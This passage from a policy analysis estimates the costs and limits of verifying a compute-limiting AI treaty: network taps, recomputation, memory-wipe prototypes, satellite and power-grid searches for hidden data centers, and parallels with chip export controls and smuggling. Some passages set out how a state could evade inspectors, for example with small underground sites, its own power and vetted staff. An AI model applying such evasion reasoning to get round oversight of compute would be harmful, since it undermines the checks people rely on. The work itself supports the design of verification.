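The supply of optical switches could also slow installation. Each pod needs one switch for the sampling, and manufacturers shipped about 10,000 in 2023, enough for about 2.6 million chips, according to market figures that Cankaya cites. Cankaya therefore suggests starting at the edge, adding storage taps over some months or a year, and installing the rest over several years unless the need is urgent.

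### What the parts list leaves out

The three guarded clusters could easily cost more than the taps at the edge. If each fills one rack with four eight-chip servers, together they hold 96 chips. At Colossus 1's average of $46,500 per chip, they would cost about $4.5 million, fifty times as much as A's edge taps. Using three independent suppliers would probably raise the price.

Whether 32 chips per cluster are enough depends on how finely A divides its records. If the ninety-day run is divided into 100,000 equal pieces, each piece is 18 chip-days of work, which 32 chips can repeat in about 13.5 hours, provided the model fits on them. To hide a second run of 10^25 FLOP in the record of a 5 × 10^25 FLOP run, A would have to misdescribe a fifth of the pieces. B would then need 14 random checks, taking about eight days, for a 95% chance of picking at least one misdescribed piece. If A misdescribed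 1% of the pieces, the same chance would require about 300 checks, or five and a half months. Smaller pieces make each check quicker, but A has to store more, because B can repeat a piece only if A has saved the model's state at or near its start.

As with counting chips, a fixed threshold becomes a smaller share of the total as the total grows. If A's run were ten times as large, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would be 2% of it, and B would need 149 checks instead of 14. If the pieces stayed the same size, recomputing them would take about ten times as long. The amount of recomputation therefore grows with total compute unless the threshold rises too.

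Recomputation confirms only what A has declared, so B still has to account for the rest of the chips' time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The data center's operator verifies as many chip-hours as possible, then argues that too few remain for a violation. They consider that argument hard to make with most methods, because someone is trying to defeat the check and algorithms keep improving. Taps help by showing traffic that doesn't match any declared task.

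Guards and staff cost money every year. In Cankaya's design, someone must continuously watch the perimeter, the tap cables, and everyone who enters and touches equipment. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people. At an assumed $150,000 per person, that is $750,000 a year, nearly as much as the one-time price of edge taps for a site ten times the size of A's. Reviewing the samples should take less labor. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector used power, memory and temperature readings to tell training from inference. The inspector would need much more testing against an operator who wants to fool it.

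Installation and failures can interrupt work that earns revenue. Cankaya estimates that one idle pod loses $100,000 in revenue a day, assuming that it sells 50 billion tokens daily at $2 per million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' revenue model implies only about $17,000 a day for the same amount of power. Even at the lower figure, a week-long stoppage at A's site would cost about $9 million, a hundred times the price of the edge taps. Splitters inside the building also pose a risk because they divert some of the light, and measurements from Meta's data centers suggest that many links have little light to spare. A brief failure on one link can interrupt a training job that uses thousands of chips.

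A also has to keep the originals. If its site served users at full capacity, the edge traffic alone would total about 650 terabytes a day by Cankaya's basic estimate, or about 58 petabytes over ninety days.

Finally, each side has to be confident that the equipment is safe. The three-cluster design makes this easier, because A and B only have to inspect simple optical parts together and can vet their own computers alone. But according to Cankaya, securing the electronics that convert light into data takes years and expensive facilities, even when the work is done for only one country's security agencies. The parties pay for design and testing once, but inspectors must check the installed equipment at every site.

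Verification would cost much more if A spread its chips over several sites. With the same 20,000 chips in ten buildings, A would still have about 78 pods, and sampling the traffic between pods would still cost about $2 million. But guarding ten posts would cost $7.5 million a year, and ten sets of recomputation clusters would cost $45 million. The clusters alone would come to nearly 5% of the value of the chips and buildings, up from about 0.5%. The buildings could share one set, but then A would have to move its secrets between sites, which Cankaya would rather avoid.

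For a site of 100 chips, the 96-chip recomputation equipment would cost about as much as the site itself, and one guard post would cost another 16% of the site's value every year. These costs make it hard to combine this kind of on-site checking with a low compute threshold.

### What prototypes have shown

The most concrete measurements come from a supporting technique, wiping a machine's memory. Wiping limits what A can carry over from one period to the next, so undeclared work can't easily accumulate, but it doesn't show what the chips did before or after. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes a prototype from the engineering firm Amodo Design.

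B sends the machine a starting number, from which the machine computes enough further numbers to fill its memory. B then asks for the numbers stored at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer, which is too little time to recompute it. If the right answers arrive in time, the numbers must fill the memory and leave almost no room for anything else. The machine has to overwrite all its memory at once, since it could otherwise keep data by moving it from one part to another.

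Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and wiped more than 1.9 of its 2 gigabytes of working memory. A straightforward version would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes at the speed of the server processor Amodo tested, but dividing the memory into chunks made it much faster. Based on tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, samdorey projects that wiping the working memory of one tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because large disks slow down sharply during long writes. Both times are projections from smaller hardware, and neither includes time for B's questions.

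If a wipe also took 43 minutes on A's machines, wiping weekly would use 0.4% of their time. A would lose about $2 million a year, based on the annual revenue of about $480 million that Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model implies for a site of this size. Wiping the disks too would take one day in seven and cost nearly $70 million a year, which is a strong reason to keep disks outside the monitored servers. *Can Governments Quickly and Cheaply Slow AI Training* suggests wipes every few minutes as one way to make secret training infeasible with current algorithms, but the prototype is much too slow for that.

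Recomputation is already in commercial use, though in a less adversarial setting than treaty verification. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a system in which several computer owners run the same task. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that one. Gensyn says the system works across different types of hardware, as it would need to for three clusters from different suppliers. But fully repeating A's run would tie up another 20,000 chips for ninety days and lose around $120 million in revenue, so a treaty verifier would have to rely on samples.

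Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the guarded clusters. They prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing its secret inputs. They are slow to produce. In one system that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100. But B needs proofs only for its samples. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of a 200,000-chip fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, B could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya extrapolates that B would need ten times as many chips, or 0.5% of the fleet.

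That calculation covers inference. *Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* proposes proofs for training, with a target overhead below 10%. It reports that earlier systems handled only inference or light adjustments to finished models, and only up to about 13 billion parameters. A 5% overhead on A's run would use as much compute as 1,000 chips running for the full ninety days, and that amount would grow in proportion to the size of the run.

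### Building the checks into the chips

Chip makers could build usage checks into the chip itself or into a small processor beside it. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, that such a processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared task. The cost per chip would be low, because firmware costs almost nothing to copy and a chip that produces its own evidence needs fewer taps and guards. These checks would help most at small sites, where guards and recomputation equipment cost too much.

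Verification that relies on new AI chips would take years to put in place, because the chips have long lead times and owners keep using the old ones after the new ones arrive. Taps can be installed in existing data centers. Cankaya rules out new chips because he wants a system that the parties could deploy within weeks or months of deciding to.

Trust in the manufacturer is an even bigger obstacle, as it is for location attestation. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the material in its circuits, without adding any parts, and that the change is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya concludes that researchers should give mutually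 trusted processors a much lower priority. That seems right for an agreement between rivals that has to start soon, but allies who already trust the same chip makers could reasonably choose differently.

Some Nvidia chips can encrypt their work so that even the data center's owner can't read it. This protects customers but makes the traffic recorded by taps much harder to check. Cankaya notes that most leading AI clusters don't encrypt their internal networks today. If they did, the parties would have to turn it off on monitored links or find another way to check the work.

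### Switching the chips off

If A and B can't agree on taps, or the taps aren't ready, A can switch chips off instead. B can use cameras, seals and power meters to confirm that a building is idle, while learning almost nothing about A's models. The equipment is cheap and familiar, but B has to keep watching because A could turn the chips back on.

Closing the site would cost A about $40 million a month at the revenue rate used above. A could limit the loss by switching off only the chips it doesn't need for declared work, which would also leave B with fewer chip-hours to account for. A could instead disconnect the fast cables between pods. Each pod could still serve users, but large training runs would become much harder, at least with methods that depend on constant communication between pods.

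Shutting down the chips might work best as a stopgap while engineers install the monitoring equipment. The length of the wait then matters more than the price of the parts, because each month with the chips off would cost A nearly twice as much as the most expensive set of taps.

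## Searching for undeclared data centers

Taps, cameras and power meters only help in buildings that B knows about. If A keeps another 20,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse, B has to search for them.

The cost of searching for that warehouse depends on the size of A's territory and above all on the smallest hidden site B needs to find, not on how much compute A declares. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is a large industrial plant, while one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

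### What satellite images show

AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalog of data centers, cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. B can photograph all three from orbit without A's consent.

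Epoch AI's staff usually start by narrowing the search area using news reports, company announcements or permits. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. The staff estimate a site's power partly by counting the fans on its cooling units, which requires much sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. When they could compare their estimates with other figures, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures.

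Smaller sites are harder to recognize. Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. A cluster of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use, and a cluster of 100 needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

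The evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts comes mainly from Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published software that classifies buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four misses are weak evidence, because software that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no rate of false alarms, which matters for cost because somebody has to check each one. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

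Some larger sites are hard to recognize too. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. It expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Thermal images can show that an ordinary-looking building gives off a lot of heat. SatVu, which sells these images, claims a resolution of 3.5 meters by day and night, according to DataCentreNews UK. But heat alone doesn't show that a building contains AI chips. Drones and aircraft can take more detailed pictures from more angles, but they need access to A's airspace, which A can refuse.

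### What electricity records add

A data center draws power at a fairly steady rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. B could therefore use a utility's records to spot a possible data center in a building that looks normal from above. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that A's utilities would have to cooperate. Wasil and colleagues suggest that B could instead obtain grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid.

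A utility can easily see a steady 10-megawatt load, but the load could also belong to a smelter, a paper mill, a chip factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, which draw up to 500 megawatts each. A 0.1-megawatt cluster blends in with millions of mid-size commercial customers.

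A could also generate its own power, which would not appear in the grid's records. This is possible even for big sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and they point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

### Following purchases and owners

Purchase records can help reveal an undeclared data center. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a country's imports of AI hardware with the needs of its declared sites and asking banks to flag unusually large purchases. B can do some of this with its own customs and bank records, without A's consent. Baker and colleagues would add records from suppliers of other specialized data-center parts, which could reveal a site even if its chips came from an unknown source.

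Local permits can also help reveal undeclared data centers. In the United States, operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the address, the owner and the generators' capacity. These documents are much less useful against a government that controls what its local authorities publish.

Ordinary business secrecy makes the records harder to interpret. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes American projects that are kept behind holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible. A search that treated every obscure holding company as suspicious would produce many false alarms. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, suggests borrowing from anti-money-laundering work by linking companies, purchases, permits and energy use in one database. Its writer calls the idea "very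 raw" and expects it to need many people and significant funding.

Researchers have attributed most AI chips to an owner but have placed far fewer in a specific data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite two Epoch AI tallies. The first attributes 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a known company, and the second places 15% of the chips in cataloged data centers. The unit is probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because *Largest AI Data Center*, a June 2026 Epoch AI analysis, gives the same 20.2 million as a measure of computing capacity.

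The 15% figure is out of date. It matches the first edition of the catalog, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the share rose to 26% in March 2026 and to 44% across 86 sites in September. By December it was 46%, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%.

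This is impressive for researchers who rely mostly on public sources, but it doesn't show that they could find a small site. Epoch AI puts the computing equipment at the 96 sites in one version of the catalog at a combined 15.1 gigawatts, an average of 157 megawatts per site. Companies had also announced many of these sites. Coverage outside the United States is thinner, though Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center by computing power. That is roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents.

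The ownership figures are also of limited use to an inspector. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides total sales among owners using company accounts and analysts' estimates, without tracking individual chips. A 1% error in the 15.7 million figure would be 157,000 H100-equivalents, nearly eight clusters like A's. B also can't infer where chips are from who owns them, because American cloud companies often build data centers abroad.

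Another 4.5 million H100-equivalents have no named owner. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of them, which would still be enough to fill fifty clusters like A's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate for China, so some of the chips it attributes to other buyers may actually be in China.

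### Insiders and intelligence agencies

Any of the people who build, wire or run a hidden data center might report it. Wasil and colleagues propose offering them money, legal support and a secure way to report. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case about its misuse of customers' funds, and three whistleblowers later received $83 million in awards. Rewards like these cost little until somebody exposes a violation. A treaty might not impose fines, however, in which case its parties would have to set aside money for the rewards.

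Whistleblowing is less likely at smaller sites because they have fewer workers. If each worker independently has a 2% chance of reporting a site in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 100 workers and 18% with ten. A government could lower the chance further by vetting the staff and cutting off their contact with outsiders. Regular interviews with employees could counter these measures, but B would need A's consent to hold them.

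Intelligence agencies, which states already fund, can look for hidden sites without A's permission. Scher and Thiergart think human intelligence could be ready to do this in under a year. Signals intelligence looks less promising because chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data inside the building. An agency watching outside connections would see only modest, intermittent traffic, and A could keep even that off the network. Sensors can detect vibration and noise from cooling equipment, even underground, but they have to be near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

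### How the work grows as the threshold falls

The number of candidates grows as B looks for smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with Pilz and Heim's counts from 2023, which include data centers of every kind. The last column shows how long a site running at full speed would take to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the example with A and B.

| Hidden site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centers worldwide above that power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
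|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 | 12 days |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | No separate estimate | 116 days |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 | 3.2 years |

A hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the agreement in about four months at full speed, or in about a year at a third of full speed. B would struggle to find a site that small, because satellite images and electricity records are already weak evidence at that size. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be easier to enforce because the same site would need more than three years at full speed. To finish sooner, A would need a larger site, which B would have a better chance of finding.

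The counts are old and probably low. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Pilz and Heim likely missed some Chinese sites and some data centers that companies run for themselves. A newer commercial database, 451 Research's Data Center Knowledge Base, lists more than 13,000 facilities of all kinds, according to Bordelon's June 2026 guide for Princeton's library. That total falls within the range for sites above 0.1 megawatts, but it includes sites with no minimum power.

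Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the cost of a search. The estimates here assume that an analyst needs one day to check each candidate from a desk, works 220 days a year and costs $150,000 a year. Checking every known data center above 10 megawatts would then cost $0.2–0.9 million, and checking every one above 0.1 megawatts would cost $7–20 million. The top of that range is about 2% of the $930 million that A's declared site is worth.

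But these buildings are all already labeled as data centers, and A would be more likely to hide its chips in one that isn't. In a search of unlabeled buildings, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. If B used software to scan a million ordinary buildings and it wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to check 10,000 buildings, at a cost of about $7 million. If they couldn't rule out 5% of those, B would want to inspect 500 buildings. A might refuse the inspections long before B ran out of money, especially if some of the buildings were military.

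Inspections are necessary because images and records are rarely conclusive on their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks states' nuclear declarations, already uses satellite images to plan its inspections. Baker and colleagues think that images and public information would help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They also warn that an undeclared cluster could sit in a hidden room inside a declared data center, so B should search declared data centers too.

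### Why tracking new chips makes the search smaller

If country B can track every new chip to a declared site, country A can fill a hidden site only with chips from before the tracking began, so one search at the start of the agreement can be enough. Without tracking, A could build a new hidden site as soon as the search ended.

Delay makes this first search harder. If the computing power of newly sold chips keeps growing at the rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, each year without tracking would multiply the untracked compute B has to account for by roughly 2.5.

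Tracking also keeps newer, more efficient chips out of hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart report that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a cluster built in five years could do the same work as today's 10-megawatt cluster on about 1 megawatt. A could then run a powerful cluster in a building that looks like a hotel from above. If A has only its old chips, the site will still need 10 megawatts and the cooling equipment to match.

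One search is enough only if the parties never lower the threshold. Suppose B first searches for sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the parties later lower the threshold to 1,000 because better algorithms have made smaller clusters dangerous. B would then have to search again for smaller sites that it had good reason to ignore the first time, and these would be much harder to find.

### Whether detection would fail first

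Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared data centers to fail before the monitoring of known chips does, because inspectors can monitor a known chip however small its cluster is, but a hidden cluster gets harder to detect as it shrinks. They add that if a state is actively hiding its work, inspectors can't rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about combining methods, because one method can find sites that another misses. If images, electricity records and informants each had a 50% chance of revealing a site, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect combined methods to do better than single ones, and concede that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect.

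The failures probably wouldn't be independent, though. A state that hides a small site underground, generates its own power and employs only a few trusted people weakens all three methods at once. Baker and colleagues favor using many layers, but they also expect these to have difficulty detecting well-hidden sites with strong security. Combining methods should work better against large sites, because it is hard to hide so much construction, equipment and staff at the same time.

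A also has to keep a hidden site secret over time. If B had a 20% chance of finding it each year, it would have a 67% chance over five years, which might deter A from building it. But a site that needs only four months to finish a prohibited run could be idle again before B found it. Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right about which part fails first, but the size at which it fails is much less certain, because estimates of it depend on one small test and on information that intelligence agencies keep secret.

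## How verifying compute differs from policing goods at a border

States already run large systems for catching hidden goods. Customs officers search for them at ports and airports, and since 2022 the United States has used export controls, the rules on what may leave a country, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The budgets and results of these systems are the closest thing to field data on the cost of keeping chips from a determined buyer. They are an imperfect guide, because customs work is easier than the work of B's inspectors in some ways and harder in others.

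### A container at the port

Before a container of servers arrives, the trader shipping it files a declaration stating its contents, its value, and who is selling and buying it. Customs software scores the shipment for risk, based on details such as the route, the trader's record and whether the price looks plausible. Officers release most containers unopened. They X-ray or open those with high scores, along with a few picked at random, and seize anything illegal. Auditors may check the importer's books months later.

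Border authorities closely inspect only a small share of cargo. In 2016 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated the share at about 5% for sea containers bound for the United States. A 2007 law requires all of these containers to be scanned at foreign ports, but the government has repeatedly postponed the requirement.

US Customs and Border Protection made 57,360 trade seizures in fiscal year 2025, up from 48,444 the year before, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. About 44% were for intellectual property violations, such as counterfeits. The agency's 465 audits brought in $235.5 million, or about $500,000 each, so checking paperwork after goods have gone through can be good value. These figures don't measure how much the officers missed.

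Thin coverage can be enough for ordinary trade because customs only has to make smuggling unprofitable. The maximum civil penalty for breaking US export controls is about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater (Mondaq, 2026). If a smuggler has a 5% chance of getting caught, and would then lose the goods and pay twice their value, the expected loss is 15% of their value. Smuggling is then profitable whenever the markup is above about 16%, though prison sentences of up to 20 years make it less attractive. But A isn't hiding chips to resell them at a profit, and B can't fine or imprison A's government. B therefore needs a much better chance of catching a violation than customs does, and has to pay for more inspection to get it.

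### Following exports abroad

BIS, the US export-control agency, decides which sales of advanced chips get a license. Its officials also carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers before or after a sale to see whether the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is small but growing. The table's 2024 figures come from its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), and the later enforcement figures come from congressional testimony by BIS head Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. The later totals come from Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The earlier number of officials abroad comes from Axios (2025).

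| Fiscal year | BIS budget | BIS positions | Enforcement budget | Enforcement positions | Enforcement officials abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $191 million | 585 | $86 million | 247 | 12 (June 2025) |
| 2026 | $235 million | no figure | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | 1,077 | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

The 2026 enforcement budget works out at about $408,000 per position, including travel, offices and everything else the unit buys. The earlier calculations assumed $150,000 a year for each guard or analyst, so their estimates are too low if treaty inspectors cost as much as BIS staff.

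Each BIS agent handles an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", although the head of an agency has an interest in asking for more staff. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. The request for 669 positions is therefore weak evidence of how many people enforcement needs.

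More visits won't help much if nobody acts on the results. In an audit of end-use checks, the Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that specialists did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavorable check. Some evidence from the inspections never reached a supervisor for review. The OIG also found weaknesses in how the Bureau of Industry and Security picked high-risk shipments to check.

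The State Department runs similar checks on arms exports. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials don't choose these cases at random, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all arms exports that are diverted.

### What smugglers have got past the controls

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, enough for seven clusters like A's. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave little evidence, and most of what exists comes from news reports, sellers' claims and court cases.

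Prosecutions give firmer figures for individual schemes. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with diverting American servers to China. Kessler describes the operation as a "multi-billion dollar" scheme that ran through Southeast Asia. Sputnik's *美媒* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian state outlet that cites NBC, puts its value at $2.5 billion. This appears to be the same case in which prosecutors describe dummy servers with copied labels.

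Colossus 1 cost an average of $46,500 per chip, including the building. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 54,000 chips. If the charges are true, one group smuggled enough hardware for nearly three clusters like A's, and that hardware was worth about twenty times the yearly budget of the unit responsible for stopping such schemes.

But export enforcement can recover some of its costs. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, according to Kessler, up from $16 million in 2024. The 2025 total is more than twice the enforcement unit's 2026 budget. In the largest recent settlement, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chip-making equipment that had gone through another country illegally. B couldn't count on income like this, because A would have to agree to pay.

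### The Chip Security Act and related bills

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make diverted chips easier to find. It would require exported AI chips to come with a way to check their location. By early December 2026, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which both chambers still had to pass. Two related measures were going into the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote use of advanced chips by Chinese firms. The Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment.

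The cost of the Chip Security Act depends heavily on how the Commerce Department applies it. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could range from location checks over the internet to periodic audits at the buyer's site. The earlier estimate for location checks was 12 to 62 cents per chip per year, while audits need people to travel. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" visits needn't be random. Owners who know when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound and applies equally to B's visits to A.

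In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Eastland reports that the company has since decided to require neoclouds (firms that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' location for US government audits. That may be good enough for commercial customers, but B would want something that A's own engineers couldn't tamper with.

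### One crossing and years of use

A customs officer doesn't have to track a container after it leaves the port, but a country verifying another's compute has to monitor the chips for as long as they can do useful work. This is the main reason verification costs more per chip.

Suppose two inspectors take a week to test 296 of A's 20,000 chips as they enter the country. At $150,000 a year each, their time costs about $6,000. A guard post at A's data center costs $750,000 a year, or $3.75 million over five years, more than 600 times as much. The inspectors only have to check the chips when they enter the country, but the guards have to make sure that nobody moves them on any day of those five years.

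The total cost of border checks also grows with the number of chips sold each year, while the cost of verification grows with the number in use. The gap between those numbers is modest today because sales are growing so fast. If the computing power of new chips doubles every nine months and chips stay in use for five years, all the chips in use have only about 1.6 times the computing power of those sold in the past year. If sales stopped growing, that ratio would eventually rise to five, and continuous monitoring would be about three times as expensive relative to border checks as it is today.

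### What an item is and what it is doing

Customs officers mostly need to know what a shipment contains. An X-ray, a label and a quick test can usually establish whether a server contains H100s, and the answer won't change next week. A country verifying another country's compute needs to know whether its H100s are being used to train a prohibited model, and that training could start an hour after the inspectors leave.

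Verifying compute costs more than inspecting goods because inspectors must establish how the chips are used, not just what they are. The most thorough set of network taps for A's site would cost about $21 million in parts, and the recomputation clusters about $4.5 million, excluding staff. Part of that money would go toward protecting A's secrets. This is hardly a concern at a port, because an officer who opens a crate learns little that isn't already in the shipping documents.

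Export officials sometimes care how goods are used, because many goods have both civilian and military uses. They usually judge the buyer. If the buyer is a hospital with no military ties, they assume it will use a machine for medicine, and an end-use check can confirm that the machine is still there. When country B verifies country A's compute under a treaty between rivals, it can't rely on judging the user, because the user is A, the party under suspicion.

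### Renting chips across a border

A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without moving them. Its data and instructions travel over the internet, so customs officers don't see the work.

As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies based in China couldn't legally buy the best chips, but it seemed they could rent time on them in neighboring countries. BIS had previously advised that supplying computing capacity was outside its export rules, because the supplier sends the user no hardware, software or technology. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that advice with a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

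The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center's owner or operator may also need permission to start using chips that are already installed for such a customer, even though the chips haven't moved. In effect, BIS has taken on part of a verifier's job, since whether a deal is legal now depends on who uses the chips after delivery.

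"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. Running at full speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the agreement between A and B. A customer could therefore stay just below the US limit and still break the agreement. The US limit adds together data centers that are linked to share work, but apparently not what one customer rents from unconnected providers.

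Companies do most of the checking. Under the rule, suppliers must identify the data center's customers and their owners, and keep records to prove it. If the data center won't tell them, the rule treats the supplier as knowing about a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This costs the government much less than posting inspectors in every building, but a customer can hide behind a shell company, and BIS still needs staff who can tell when records are false.

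A treaty could handle rented chips more directly. If the data center is in a member state, B's inspectors can check the work itself, using the same taps and recomputation for local and foreign customers, so it matters less who ordered the work. If it is in a country outside the treaty, B has to rely on ownership records and the chip supplier's cooperation, as BIS does.

### Where B has the easier job

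A smuggler only has to hide goods until they reach the buyer, which may take a few days. A country concealing AI compute has to hide a working data center, and if the site is large, its power and cooling equipment stay visible for months. Customs officers have no such signs to look for once contraband has crossed the border. The verifying country's advantage fades, however, for sites below about 10 megawatts.

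Chips are also easier to identify than most contraband. One kilogram of cocaine is much like another, and users soon consume it. If officers seize an AI chip, they can use its serial number to trace it to the first buyer. Only a few companies make the chips, while customs services deal with huge numbers of sellers, many of which they have never heard of.

Chips become less useful as they age, so hiding them becomes less attractive, but most would still work. If 0.45% of chips fail each year, as at the American supercomputing center described earlier, about 98% of a hidden stock would still work after five years. Their electricity bill would be about ten times that of new chips doing the same work. A state that badly wants a prohibited model may be willing to pay that, so B still has to account for old chips.

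### Where the two jobs are alike

Small quantities are hard to catch in both cases. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers, which could travel in one van. Koopmanschap and Barten expect diverting chips in transit to become easier as the number needed for a violation falls.

Customs and verification could help each other, for example when smugglers split up a shipment. Suppose smugglers send 20,000 chips in 100 boxes, and customs officers open 5% of all boxes and recognize every chip they see. On average, 19,000 chips get through, so the inspections hardly reduce the supply. But there is a 99% chance that officers open at least one of the boxes. If they tell the verifying country about that seizure, which is one among thousands for customs, it could be the evidence that justifies an inspection.

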